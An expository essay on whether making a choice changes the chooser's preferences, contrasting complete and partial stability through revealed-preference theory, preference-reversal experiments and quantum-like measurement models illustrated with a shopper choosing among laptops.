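# Complete and Partial Stability of Preferences: Does Making a Choice Change the Chooser?

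## What it means to reveal a preference without changing it

In choice theory, the stability of a preference concerns how acting on it affects it. Suppose a shopper hesitates between a Toshiba laptop and a Compaq, then buys the Toshiba. On the usual account, she already preferred the Toshiba, and her purchase merely let an observer find that out. On a rival account, she had no settled preference beforehand, and choosing helped form one.

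Economists mostly assume that a choice reveals a preference without changing it, partly because this lets an analyst pool a person's choices from different days as evidence about the same preferences. Many psychologists doubt this assumption. In *Measurable Systems and Behavioral Sciences*, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky describe an intermediate position, in which a choice changes the chooser, but only as much as needed to produce an answer.

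### Rankings, menus and the Weak Axiom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone rates one thing above another. A person's preferences form an ordering when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. Economists have mostly not gone that far, but they kept the method, known as revealed preference, of observing what someone chooses from various sets of options and inferring the ordering from those choices.

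*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) defines a choice function as a rule that assigns to every menu the one item a person chooses from it. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference requires that if she chooses x from a menu that also contains y, she never chooses y from a menu that also contains x. For someone who always picks exactly one item, this is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options she did not pick never changes her pick. A choice function is consistent with maximising some preference relation exactly when it satisfies this condition.

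The shop now adds a third laptop, a Dell, and the shopper chooses the Toshiba from the three. When the Dell is out of stock, she chooses the Compaq. Her choices violate the Weak Axiom because she picks the Toshiba over the Compaq the first time and does the reverse the second time. Rubinstein and Salant use a case with this structure to show that, once the axiom fails, it matters whether a choice is made all at once or in stages. If the salesman shows her all three laptops at once, she leaves with the Toshiba. If he first offers her the Dell and, when she declines it, asks her to choose between the other two, she leaves with the Compaq.

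A choice function has one entry for each menu and doesn't record when the shopper chose or what she chose before. *Choice with Time* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2017) calls the process that a choice function describes "timeless". Real menus arrive one after another, so an analyst who fills in the function from Monday's and Tuesday's choices assumes, even when the axiom holds, that the shopper would have made the same choice from Tuesday's menu if it had come first. If Monday's choice changed her, the two entries describe her in different conditions, and a violation of the axiom need not mean that she was inconsistent in either.

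Satisfying the axiom is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose the shopper was undecided, picked the Toshiba from three laptops on Monday, and stuck with it over the Compaq on Tuesday because she had already picked it. Her choices satisfy the axiom, but if she had seen the two-laptop menu first, she might have settled on the Compaq and stuck with that.

One remedy is to record when each choice is made. Ferreira and Gravel let the choice function depend on the period as well as the menu, so the chooser can pick differently from the same menu at different times. We can then test for an unchanging strict ranking by checking that no later choice contradicts what earlier choices revealed, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. But they also point out that any behaviour is consistent with preferences that change every period. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, recounts a similar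 complaint made in 1953 by the psychologist George Katona, that a defender of utility theory can always blame a failed prediction on a change of taste. A theory that says choosing changes the chooser's preferences is therefore useful only if it limits how they can change.

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky restrict the consistency condition to choices that follow one another immediately, and to menus small enough for the person to compare everything on them at once (three items or fewer in their illustrations). If she picks an item from a menu and then faces a smaller menu drawn from it that still includes that item, she picks it again. If she picks from the smaller menu first and then faces the larger one, she may keep her item or switch to one of the new ones, but she does not switch to an item she has just passed over. Neither rule covers what she would have chosen if the menus had come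 in the opposite order, so a person can obey both and still be changed by each choice she makes.

### The type, and two ways of not knowing it

Game theorists have their own version of the fixed chooser. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, analysed games whose players lack information about one another, such as price competition between two firms that do not know each other's costs. He gave each player a type, which is a list of the attributes that matter to play, including resources, payoff parameters and beliefs. His model treats types as if chance drew them before the game begins. Each player knows their own type but has only probabilities for the others' types.

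A firm that sees its rival's price can revise its probabilities about the rival's type, but the price does not change that type. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky point out that in Harsanyi's framework, choosing affects payoffs and leaves the type unchanged. This assumption seems harmless for production costs, because announcing a price does not by itself make a factory cheaper to run, but it is a substantive claim about tastes and attitudes. Harsanyi allows that players may not know even their own utility functions, but he has each player average over the parameters nobody knows, which treats those parameters as already having values.

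Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn (2018), in *Type Indeterminacy*, drop that last assumption. They distinguish an unknown preference, which exists but which somebody lacks information about, from an indeterminate one, where there is no single fact to know before the choice. When a preference is indeterminate, the choice makes it definite instead of just revealing it, so neither the chooser nor an analyst with perfect information could have named it beforehand. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky illustrate the idea with the question "Do you feel angry?" Someone feeling a jumble of emotions may answer yes and become angry by answering. Before the question, it may have been neither true nor false that she was angry.

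Philosophers draw a similar distinction without referring to measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps in a ranking that can close in only one way, typically because reflection would uncover an existing preference, from gaps that can close in several ways, where the outcome is undetermined. The shopper's hesitation could be either. Watching her buy one laptop will not show which, nor will watching a thousand shoppers buy one each. If 60 per cent take the Toshiba, perhaps 60 per cent preferred it all along, or perhaps every shopper was undecided and had a 0.6 probability of choosing it. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues accept that, for a single choice situation, their description is equivalent to the ordinary probabilistic one. The two can make different predictions only for a sequence of choices.

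Hesitation also has an older, more ordinary explanation. In 1936 the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen described a consumer who cannot always tell which of two options is better, and who therefore picks each with some probability when offered the same choice repeatedly. Lenfant traces a line of probabilistic theories of the consumer back to him. If her hesitation is of this kind, it can remain after the purchase, and she may well pick the other laptop tomorrow. An indeterminate chooser, however, gives the same answer if she is asked the same question again immediately. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky build this repeatability into their theory and acknowledge that it rules out random preferences of the older kind.

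### When different questions give different rankings

Procedure invariance is the principle that a person's ranking of options should not depend on the method used to elicit it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates this with weighing. We can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options resembles using the pan balance, and naming a price for each resembles using the sliding scale, but choosing and pricing often give different rankings.

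In the best-known demonstration, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Typically, one bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24, while the other gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, yet about 88 per cent set a higher selling price on the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had just chosen the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the exercise with a list of thirteen possible artifacts to control, hoping to discredit it for economics, but the reversals remained. Other experimenters eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

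A reversal of this kind could come from intransitive preferences or from a failure of procedure invariance. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by also having people choose between each bet and a cash amount. Reversals appeared at the usual rate of 40 to 50 per cent. Only a tenth of them involved intransitive choices. The rest violated procedure invariance, mostly because people priced the long shot above the value their own choices implied.

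Tversky, Kahneman and Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than reading them off a "master list". Slovic illustrates three views of values with an old joke about baseball umpires, which Tversky and Richard Thaler had adapted to the subject. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the view that values exist, like body temperature, and people report them with some bias. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them, which corresponds to the view that people construct their values when asked. Slovic finds the evidence most compatible with the third view, at least for choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar, such as those about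 jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

This evidence does not prove that choosing changes the chooser. In one problem that Slovic reports, one of two highway safety programmes saved more lives, but at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes directly, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of the choices implied by their figures favoured that programme. Because the two methods were used with different people, the discrepancy cannot have come from one answer altering another. It fits a population with perfectly stable values and two biased ways of measuring them, which is the first umpire's position. It also fits people who build a preference on the spot and keep nothing of it afterwards. Choosing changes the chooser only if an answer, however the person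 arrived at it, has a lasting effect that influences the next one.

### Complete and partial stability

Complete stability is the assumption that, in the words of Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, "revealing preferences does not affect them at all". It means only that choosing or answering does not by itself change the type. Someone can hold it and still think that preferences change over a lifetime, or that people sometimes choose badly. The assumption is not limited to theories of perfect rationality. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues propose that risk preferences are not stable, but observe that stability is assumed both by expected utility theory and by prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky built to describe how people's risky choices depart from expected utility theory.

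A chooser may be hesitating when she has to choose. Under partial stability, she resolves only as much of the hesitation as the answer requires, and the remaining uncertainty stays "untouched". Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, who use the term "ideal measurement" for a choice that disturbs the type as little as its result allows, explain it with a person choosing one item out of three. Suppose the items are a Toshiba, a Compaq and a Dell laptop, and the shopper hesitates among all six possible rankings. To pick the Toshiba, she has to rank it first. She does not have to rank the Compaq against the Dell, and under partial stability she doesn't, so two of the six rankings remain open after the purchase. If buying the Toshiba also made her decide that the Dell was the worst of the three, the purchase would have changed her more than it had to, and partial stability would not hold for her.

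An observer who believed in complete stability would also be down to two rankings after seeing the purchase, but he would think that one of them was already true before she entered the shop. Two choices are incompatible if making one alters the result of the other. Only a partially stable chooser can have incompatible choices, and for her, making a new choice can reopen a question she had already settled. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky suggest that she may remember her earlier choice and yet feel that she has changed.

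Partial stability limits how much a choice disturbs preferences, but it does not guarantee that past preferences survive. It is less demanding than the classical assumption in one respect, because an answer has to repeat only when the same question follows immediately, and not after an incompatible choice in between. But it is still quite demanding, since nothing obvious guarantees that real people resolve their hesitation with the smallest possible change. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky themselves say that the property may be best viewed as an approximation, and they call their whole discussion of its use in the social sciences highly explorative.

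### Changes that nobody disputes

Preferences change, and a defender of complete stability can accept this when something other than the choice causes the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists blood sugar and hormones, age, habit, imitation of others and the influence of parents. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky give the example of a runner whose thirst changes between the start and end of a marathon. They set such cases aside by considering only choices made so close together that nothing else has time to change. Addiction belongs here too, as long as the drug, not the act of choosing it, causes the change. Someone who chose a cigarette but never received it would have made the same choice without the drug's effect on her body.

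New information is harder to exclude, because making a choice often provides some. A diner who orders an unfamiliar dish finds out how it tastes, and Ferreira and Gravel model a chooser who tries things in this way before forming a preference over them. A menu can also be informative. A visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host also offers cocaine. These choices violate the Weak Axiom, but the natural explanation is that the visitor has learned something about the host.

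When goods complement each other, buying one can seem to change a person's preferences without changing them. After buying a laptop, a shopper wants a laptop bag that she had no use for that morning. Her ranking of whole outcomes may be the same as before: laptop with bag, laptop alone, keeping the money, and bag without a laptop. The purchase changed which of these outcomes she could still reach. Preference theorists usually avoid this confusion by requiring options to be mutually exclusive, so the option is "a bag in addition to the laptop" rather than "a bag".

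Ferreira and Gravel also describe a case that is harder to classify, in which a chooser with a single fixed ranking sometimes repeats her last choice out of inertia. Her earlier choice affects the later one, though her ranking stays the same. Whether this counts as a change in the chooser depends on whether her type includes her habits. It does, because her type is defined as everything about her that bears on what she will choose.

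To judge a particular case, a reader can first describe each option as a complete outcome and check that the chooser did not learn a new fact, change physically or use the goods between choices. The next step is to offer the same choice again at once. If the answer varies, the first choice did not establish a settled preference, and noise is a simpler explanation than a preference formed by choosing. If the answer stays the same, the reader can offer a different choice and then repeat the first. A changed answer is now evidence against complete stability, provided that people who waited as long without the intervening choice changed theirs less often. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence because the two choices may be unrelated, so it is worth trying the reverse order and other pairs before concluding much. To tell partial stability from a deeper disturbance, the reader can check whether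 preferences also changed on a comparison that the choice did not need to settle, such as the Compaq against the Dell. This check should allow for the possibility that people who pick the Toshiba already differed from the others on that comparison.

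## Writing down partial stability: a choice that settles only what it must

Suppose the shopper has bought the Toshiba, and an observer wants to know whether the purchase changed her attitude to the Compaq and the Dell. If she had never decided between those two, he has no earlier ranking to compare with her present one. But she may still lean towards one of them as strongly as she did before. To check that, he needs a way to describe someone who leans towards one option without having decided.

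Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky borrow only the mathematics of quantum mechanics, a field that has always dealt with objects that change when someone measures them. Brody (2023), in *Quantum formalism for cognitive psychology*, does the same, and points out that modelling a mind this way does not require the brain to run on quantum effects. In one of his examples, a person guesses how a tossed coin has landed. The coin already shows heads or tails, but the person's mind is in neither state until they guess.

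### Measurements that can change what they measure

In this framework a system is anything that one can measure, and a measurement is an interaction with it that gives a result an observer can record. Choosing from a menu counts, and so does answering a questionnaire. The system's state holds the information that past measurements have given about it, and it is the basis for predicting future ones. When the system is a person, her state is her type. A model of a measurable system has to specify:

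- the set of possible states;
- for every state and measurement, the probability of each outcome;
- for every state, measurement and outcome, the state that the system moves to.

Under complete stability the last item has no work to do, because a fully described person stays in the same state whatever she chooses.

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky require every measurement to be repeatable, or "first-kind" in the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's term. A measurement can fail this requirement because the system changes on its own between attempts, because the instrument is noisy, or because the measurement is really a chain of incompatible ones. For example, someone who faces a long menu may compare the items two at a time, and a later comparison can undo the result of an earlier one. They therefore treat choices from small menus as their basic measurements and do not assume that a choice from a large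 menu will be repeated. Whether people repeat a given choice is an empirical question.

The simplest illustration is a fly in a box. Two removable partitions divide the box into four rooms: left front, left back, right front and right back. An observer can ask only two questions, "left or right?" and "front or back?" To answer the first, he has to lift the partition between front and back, which lets the fly move between the two rooms in its half. When he puts the partition back, the fly may be in either room. To answer the second, he has to lift the partition between left and right, so the fly may end up on either side. Once he has found the fly on the left, he will find it there every time as long as he asks only "left or right?" If he asks "front or back?" in between, he is as likely to find it on the right next time as on the left.

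A state is mixed if it is a lottery over other states, as when the observer knows only that a coin toss decided which half the fly went into. Otherwise it is pure, and it represents the most that anyone can know using the available measurements. In a classical system, a pure state fixes the answer to every question, so any uncertainty comes from missing information that further measurement can supply. The fly's box, by contrast, has four pure states (left, right, front and back), and in each of them the two answers to one of the questions are equally likely. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky call such pure states dispersed.

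A system with dispersed pure states also has measurements that change its state, and some of those measurements are incompatible. When a pure state leaves the answer to a question uncertain, answering that question must change the state, because the answer is then certain to repeat. If a pure state already determines the answer to every question, measurement need not change it, and no measurement can disturb the result of another.

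The fly is always in one particular room. The observer cannot use that fact because each of his two questions stirs the fly up. With a glass lid, he could see where the fly was and predict the first answer to either question. So an ordinary system can have dispersed pure states when there are limits on how anyone can question it. Similarly, incompatible choices would show that choosing affects the chooser, but they would not prove that there was no fact about her preference beforehand.

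### Properties, and four modest-looking axioms

The theory's axioms are about properties. A property is a set of states in which a particular answer, or one of a group of answers, is certain. For example, all the types that would definitely pick the Toshiba from three laptops form a property.

Under Axiom 1, if two measurements test for the same property, the chance of finding it does not depend on which one the observer uses. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky describe a chooser who violates this axiom. She has three possible states, and in each she picks a different item from the menu of a, b and c. In the state where she picks c, she never picks a from that menu. When offered only a and b, however, she picks a half the time and moves into the state where she would pick a from all three. Choosing a from either menu would show that she is in that state, but the chance of finding her there is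 zero with the full menu and one half with the smaller one.

This axiom resembles procedure invariance but is weaker, because it covers only repeatable measurements made on a person in the same state. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky doubt that naming a price is a single measurement, since it may take a series of incompatible ones. Reversals between choosing and pricing therefore need not violate Axiom 1.

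The next three axioms require certain measurements to exist. For any two properties, some measurement can establish that a system has both (Axiom 2). For every pure state, some measurement can establish that the system is in exactly that state (Axiom 3). When one property implies another, a single measurement can test for both (Axiom 4). These requirements restrict how far a chooser with incompatible choices can depart from classical choice theory, where they seem harmless because compatible choices can always be combined into a bigger one.

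### The smallest change that fits the answer

Now take a person in state s who gives some answer. Let F be the set of states in which that answer is certain, and F⊥ the set of states in which it is impossible. Repeatability already requires her new state to be in F, but F may contain many states, and repeatability does not favour one over another. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky call the measurement ideal if, for every starting state, the new state lies in

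F ∧ (s ∨ F⊥)

or is a lottery over states that do. Here s ∨ F⊥ is the smallest property that contains both s and everything in F⊥, and ∧ picks out what two properties have in common. In other words, begin with the state she was in, allow adjustments that use only states in which the answer is impossible, and keep the results in which the answer is certain. She may discard the part of her type that conflicts with her answer, and nothing else.

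If the answer was already certain, an ideal measurement therefore leaves a pure type unchanged, because there is nothing to discard. Complete stability is the special case in which every answer is certain beforehand. An ideal choice also never moves a chooser into a state orthogonal to her old one (two states are orthogonal if some measurement can tell them apart with certainty).

Axiom 5 says that for any list of mutually exclusive properties that together cover all the possibilities, there is an ideal measurement with one answer for each property. It does not say that every way of asking a question is ideal. Sudbery (2024), in *Whose projection postulate?*, traces the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1930 recognised that different ways of measuring the same quantity might disturb a system differently, and built his rule on the one that caused "the minimum of disturbance". Someone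 can therefore accept Axiom 5 and still doubt that a particular choice, such as buying a laptop from a pushy salesman, is an ideal measurement.

Even an ideal measurement can leave it unclear where the system ends up. Suppose the fly's box has three columns (left, centre and right) instead of two, and the observer has just found the fly at the front, so each column is equally likely. He then asks whether the fly is in the left column and learns that it is not. The definition of an ideal measurement allows the new state to be an even lottery between centre and right, but it also allows the fly to end up in the centre every time. The lottery is the natural conclusion, but it would take the fly from a pure state to a mixed one. Axiom 6 excludes such systems by requiring the formula above to pick out a single pure state. So if a person's type was as fully specified as possible before she chose,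 it is equally specific afterwards, and the theory determines what it is.

### Projection: the same idea in geometry

Ordinary geometry satisfies all six axioms and is much easier to calculate with. Each pure type is represented by an arrow of length one in a space with as many dimensions as needed. Each possible answer to a question corresponds to a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and the subspaces for different answers are at right angles to one another. For any answer, her arrow is the sum of a part p that lies in the answer's subspace and a part q at right angles to it. The probability that she gives the answer is the squared length of p, which equals cos²φ if φ is the angle between her arrow and p. By Pythagoras's theorem, the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. If she gives the answer, her new type is p stretched back to length one.

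This projection is the ideal measurement from the previous definition. Combining her old arrow with arrows from F⊥ can change q in any way, but it can only rescale p. So the only combinations that lie in F are multiples of p, which all represent the same type. If her arrow was already in F, q is zero and nothing changes.

The geometry is also more general than it looks. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky note that axioms like theirs lead to a structure of subspaces when a system does not split into separate parts, apart from a few small cases such as the fly's box.

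The projected arrow is the one in F closest to where she started. Sudbery shows that the projection rule therefore follows for any measurement that is repeatable and disturbs the system as little as possible. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (2017) instead derives the rule from a requirement of consistent planning. In *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026) present projection as the textbook starting point for models of decisions, but they find the usual talk of a mental state "collapsing" mystifying. They prefer to model a decision as a process in which the state settles over time.

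A coarse answer corresponds to a large subspace and leaves many possibilities open. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues give an example in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025). They imagine a woman named Anita whose mood has 101 levels, from very tense through undecided to very relaxed. She says she is relaxed if her mood is at any level above undecided. That answer projects her type onto a 50-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of those levels, and her leanings among them keep their proportions.

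### Six rankings of three laptops

Here a is the Toshiba, b the Compaq and c the Dell, and abc is the ranking that puts a first and c last. Suppose the shopper hesitates among all six rankings with these weights: abc 0.3, acb 0.1, bac 0.2, bca 0.1, cab 0.2 and cba 0.1. Her type is a superposition, an arrow in a six-dimensional space with one axis for each ranking. The arrow's coordinates are the square roots of the weights, such as 0.548 on the abc axis and 0.316 on the acb axis.

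She now chooses a from the three. Only abc and acb put a first, and their axes span a plane. Projecting her arrow onto that plane keeps its first two coordinates and sets the other four to zero. The squared length of the projected arrow is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is the probability that she chooses a. Dividing both coordinates by the square root of 0.4 brings the arrow back to length one and gives 0.866 and 0.5. Their squares are 0.75 and 0.25.

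Before the choice, abc had three times the weight of acb, and it still does. This unchanged ratio is what it means for partial stability to leave the remaining uncertainty untouched. If the shop then asks her to choose between b and c, she picks b with probability 0.75.

Conditional probability gives the same numbers without any arrows. We remove the rankings that do not begin with a, then rescale the probabilities of the other two so that they add up to one. Brody shows that projection gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, as long as all the choices are compatible. All choices from menus drawn from a, b and c are compatible here, because each reveals part of one complete ranking.

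### Four choosers who pick the same laptop

A purchase with these probabilities could come from at least four kinds of chooser.

The first chooser has had a fixed ranking all along. The weights describe the observer's ignorance, or the mix of customers who come into the shop. When he sees her buy a, he raises his probability for the ranking abc from 0.3 to 0.75, but her ranking doesn't change.

The second is partially stable, as above.

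The third settles her whole ranking when she chooses. When she picks a, she also decides between b and c, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, although the choice doesn't require it. She follows a rule that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for physics in 1932. In Kirkpatrick's *Translation of G. Lüders' Über die Zustandsänderung durch den Meßprozeß*, the physicist Gerhart Lüders objects that a measurement that reveals little should also change little. His extreme case is a measurement with only one possible result, like a menu with one item, which reveals nothing and should leave the system unchanged. In 1951 Lüders proposed the projection rule instead, apparently unaware that Dirac had already stated it.

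The fourth chooser goes through the three laptops to find her favourite, and doing so randomises whatever leaning she had between the other two. After choosing a, she is equally likely to prefer b or c.

An observer can identify the fourth chooser from laptop choices alone. If he first asks her to choose between b and c, she picks b with probability 0.6, the combined weight of abc, bac and bca. If he asks after the choice from three, the probability is only 0.5: 0.4 × 0.5 from when she first chose a, plus 0.3 from when she first chose b and sticks with it. For the other three choosers, the probability after the choice from three is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3, which is still 0.6. Every sequence of choices among a, b and c has the same probability for those three, so no such sequence can separate them.

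To go further, the observer needs an incompatible question. Suppose the salesman can ask whether she thinks of a laptop as a tool or a luxury, and that this question is compatible with her choice of a from the three but incompatible with the choice between b and c. Axiom 5 guarantees that such a question exists but doesn't specify what it is. In the plane spanned by abc and acb, let the "tool" arrow lie at 45 degrees to each axis.

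After choosing a, the partially stable shopper's arrow lies 30 degrees from the abc axis and 15 degrees from "tool", so she answers "tool" with probability cos² 15°, or 0.93. The shopper who has settled her whole ranking has her arrow on one of the two axes, each 45 degrees from "tool", so she answers "tool" with probability 0.5. For the shopper with a fixed ranking, the six weights don't constrain the probability of this answer.

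The weights do not fully describe the partially stable shopper either. If her coordinate along the acb axis were −0.5 instead of 0.5, its square would be the same, and so would all her choices among the laptops. But her arrow would lie 75 degrees from "tool", and she would give that answer with probability 0.07. Such a sign affects only her answers to incompatible questions.

Since the observer does not know the sign in advance, a test that relies on repetition is more useful. *Discriminating between the von Neumann and Lüders reduction rule* (Hegerfeldt and Sala Mayato, 2011) describes such a test for a physical instrument whose workings are unknown. The observer asks a finer question, applies the instrument again, and checks whether the answer to the finer question survives. If it does, the observer repeats the procedure with a second finer question that is incompatible with the first.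 In the shop, the instrument is the choice from three laptops, and the finer questions are b against c and then tool against luxury. The table gives the probabilities for someone who has just chosen a.

| What happens next | Ranking fixed all along | Partially stable | Whole ranking settled | Other two scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks b over c | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After picking b over c, she chooses a from the three again. She then picks b over c again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
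| She answers "tool" | any value | 0.93 or 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After answering "tool", she chooses a from the three again. She then answers "tool" again | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After picking b over c, she answers the tool question. She then picks b over c again | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth row distinguishes partial stability from a ranking settled by the choice. Choosing a again doesn't change a partially stable shopper, because the answer was already certain. A shopper whose ranking is settled by the choice also decides between b and c whenever she chooses from the three, which reopens the tool question. Only the last row distinguishes a partially stable shopper from one who had a fixed ranking all along, since both pass the repetition test.

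With real people, memory and a wish to look consistent could also produce a 1 in any of these rows, a problem that a physicist's instrument doesn't have.

Which rule applies may depend on how the person decides. Hegerfeldt and Sala Mayato conclude that both rules are legitimate for physical measurements and that the details of the apparatus determine which one holds. Kirkpatrick, discussing Lüders's paper, largely agrees. Hegerfeldt and Sala Mayato also identify an intermediate case, in which a measurement settles more than its result requires but less than everything.

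Even a sensible way of choosing can settle more than it must, depending on the result. Suppose a shopper runs a knockout contest, comparing a with b and then the winner with c. If a wins both times, she still hasn't compared b with c, so the choice has changed her preferences as little as possible. But if a beats b and then loses to c, she has settled on the complete ranking c, a, b, when she only needed to put c first.

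### How much the assumption asks, and what it erases

The knockout contest shows why minimal disturbance is a demanding assumption even for someone who decides efficiently. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues mention two other possibilities, that the search for a favourite upsets the initial state entirely and that deciding fixes the whole ranking. Either would violate partial stability, which they call the minimal perturbation principle. They offer their model as an idealisation and expect that finding a good one for a particular case will take some trial and error.

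Their other reservation is about symmetry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a division of money, and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Suppose that each game offers a player two options, each corresponding to a single arrow. The probability of moving from one arrow to another depends only on the angle between them, which is the same in both directions. So a player who has just made a selfish proposal must be exactly as likely to defect as a player who has just defected is to make a selfish proposal. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues do not expect this symmetry to hold in general, and they think most choices in social science are probably coarse, meaning that their answers correspond to planes or larger subspaces. Coarse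 choices do not have to be symmetric. This exemption makes the model more believable, but it also means that a failure of symmetry would not refute it.

A measurement also erases information about the earlier type, a consequence that Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky regard as less attractive. Suppose a second shopper has weights of 0.6 on abc, 0.2 on acb and 0.2 on bac. This shopper has a probability of 0.8 of choosing a, against 0.4 for the shopper above. Once each has chosen a, both have weights of 0.75 on abc and 0.25 on acb. If the signs of their coordinates also match, they are now the same type and will behave alike in every later choice, even though one was eager to buy a and the other reluctant. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary experience of regretting a purchase.

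An incompatible question can erase the effect of even an explicit answer. In the last row of the table, the partially stable shopper picks b over c, answers one question about tools and luxuries, and is then once again equally likely to pick b or c.

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky give two limits on how much a choice changes the chooser. First, they expect a person to consist of several separate systems, so a choice about laptops need not change what she thinks about holidays. Second, within one system, an ideal choice erases everything about the earlier type only if it is complete, meaning that its answer corresponds to a single arrow. A coarse choice preserves part of the earlier type, as when the purchase left the 3-to-1 leaning between abc and acb unchanged. They also assume that, at some higher level, the person accepts changes of taste that no new information explains.

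Later researchers have found the loss of earlier answers harder to accept. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) argues that people would repeat their first answer to many questions even after answering another in between, while the order of the questions still affects what they say. Projection can produce either pattern, but not both for the same pair of questions. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports an experiment that supports the theory. But Busemeyer and colleagues later concluded that the projection rule cannot adequately account for people's memory of their own recent answers when question order matters, and turned to more general models of measurement, which keep a record of earlier answers.

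In *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) go further and argue that models of advanced cognition should use measurements that are repeatable but do not follow the projection rule. Such measurements describe the choices of the shoppers who settle or scramble more than they need to. In one model that Fuyama and colleagues favour, the two questions would be compatible if people answered them with minimal disturbance, so the order matters only because each answer changes the person more than it has to.

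## Working out where the two assumptions predict different choices

When all of a person's choices are compatible, partial and complete stability predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only when one choice can alter the result of another.

### When every choice is compatible

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues derive this result from a restated Weak Axiom, which Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky also use. It requires that, in consecutive choices from small menus, a chooser keeps her item when the menu shrinks if it is still there, and when the menu grows, she never switches to an item she has just passed over.

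The axiom does not apply to menus that merely overlap, so by itself it allows a shopper to pick the Toshiba (a) over the Compaq (b), the Compaq over the Dell (c), and the Dell over the Toshiba.

Compatibility rules this out. Suppose she picks a over b, then b over c, and then chooses from all three. She has just passed over c, so she cannot pick it. If she makes the first two choices in the opposite order, she makes the same picks, but she has just passed over b, so she cannot pick b. The order cannot affect her choice from the three, so she must pick a both times. By this reasoning, all her choices fit a single ranking.

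The chooser may still be undecided between several rankings, but an observer could not tell, because asking a compatible question first does not change the total weight of the rankings that favour a given answer.

Compatible choices can be correlated, so one can predict another without affecting it. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues imagine someone who chooses between holidays in Tunisia and Italy, and between shares in two telephone companies. Suppose the weights are 3/8 for Tunisia with the first company, 3/8 for Italy with the second, and 1/8 for each of the other combinations. Someone who has just bought shares in the first company chooses Tunisia with probability 3/4. But half of all people with these weights choose Tunisia, whether or not they choose shares first.

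### Four laptops, at most three at a time

The shop now adds a fourth laptop, a Lenovo (d). In a model that appears in both papers, the shopper can compare up to three laptops at once. Two choices are compatible if their menus together contain at most three laptops, and incompatible if they contain all four. Choosing between a and b is compatible with choosing from a, b and c, but not with choosing between c and d.

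In this model, two consecutive choices always satisfy the restated axiom. The axiom applies only when one menu is contained in another that has at most three items. Together, two such menus leave out at least one laptop, so the choices are compatible and both fit a single ranking of three laptops.

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues argue that she can violate transitivity over a longer sequence. In their example, she picks a from a, b and c, then b from b, c and d, and finally c from a and c. The axiom does not cover any of these steps, because no menu contains the one before or after it. But she has chosen a over b, b over c, and c over a.

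Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky give probabilities under which this cycle can occur. When a new laptop replaces one of the three she has ranked, she keeps the order of the remaining two, and the new one is equally likely to come first, second or third. If she starts with the ranking a, b, c, she completes the cycle with probability 5/18, or about 28 per cent.

However, these probabilities conflict with the model's compatibility rule. The menus {a, b} and {a, d} leave out c, so choosing between a and d should not change her preference for a over b. But with the probabilities above, she can end up ranking only a, c and d after that choice, and then she may pick b over a.

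If the rule holds and each choice changes her preferences as little as possible, the cycle cannot happen. When she picks b from b, c and d, she ranks it above c and d. Both rankings are compatible with her earlier choice of a over b, so she still prefers a to b. Since she now ranks a above b and b above c, she must pick a over c.

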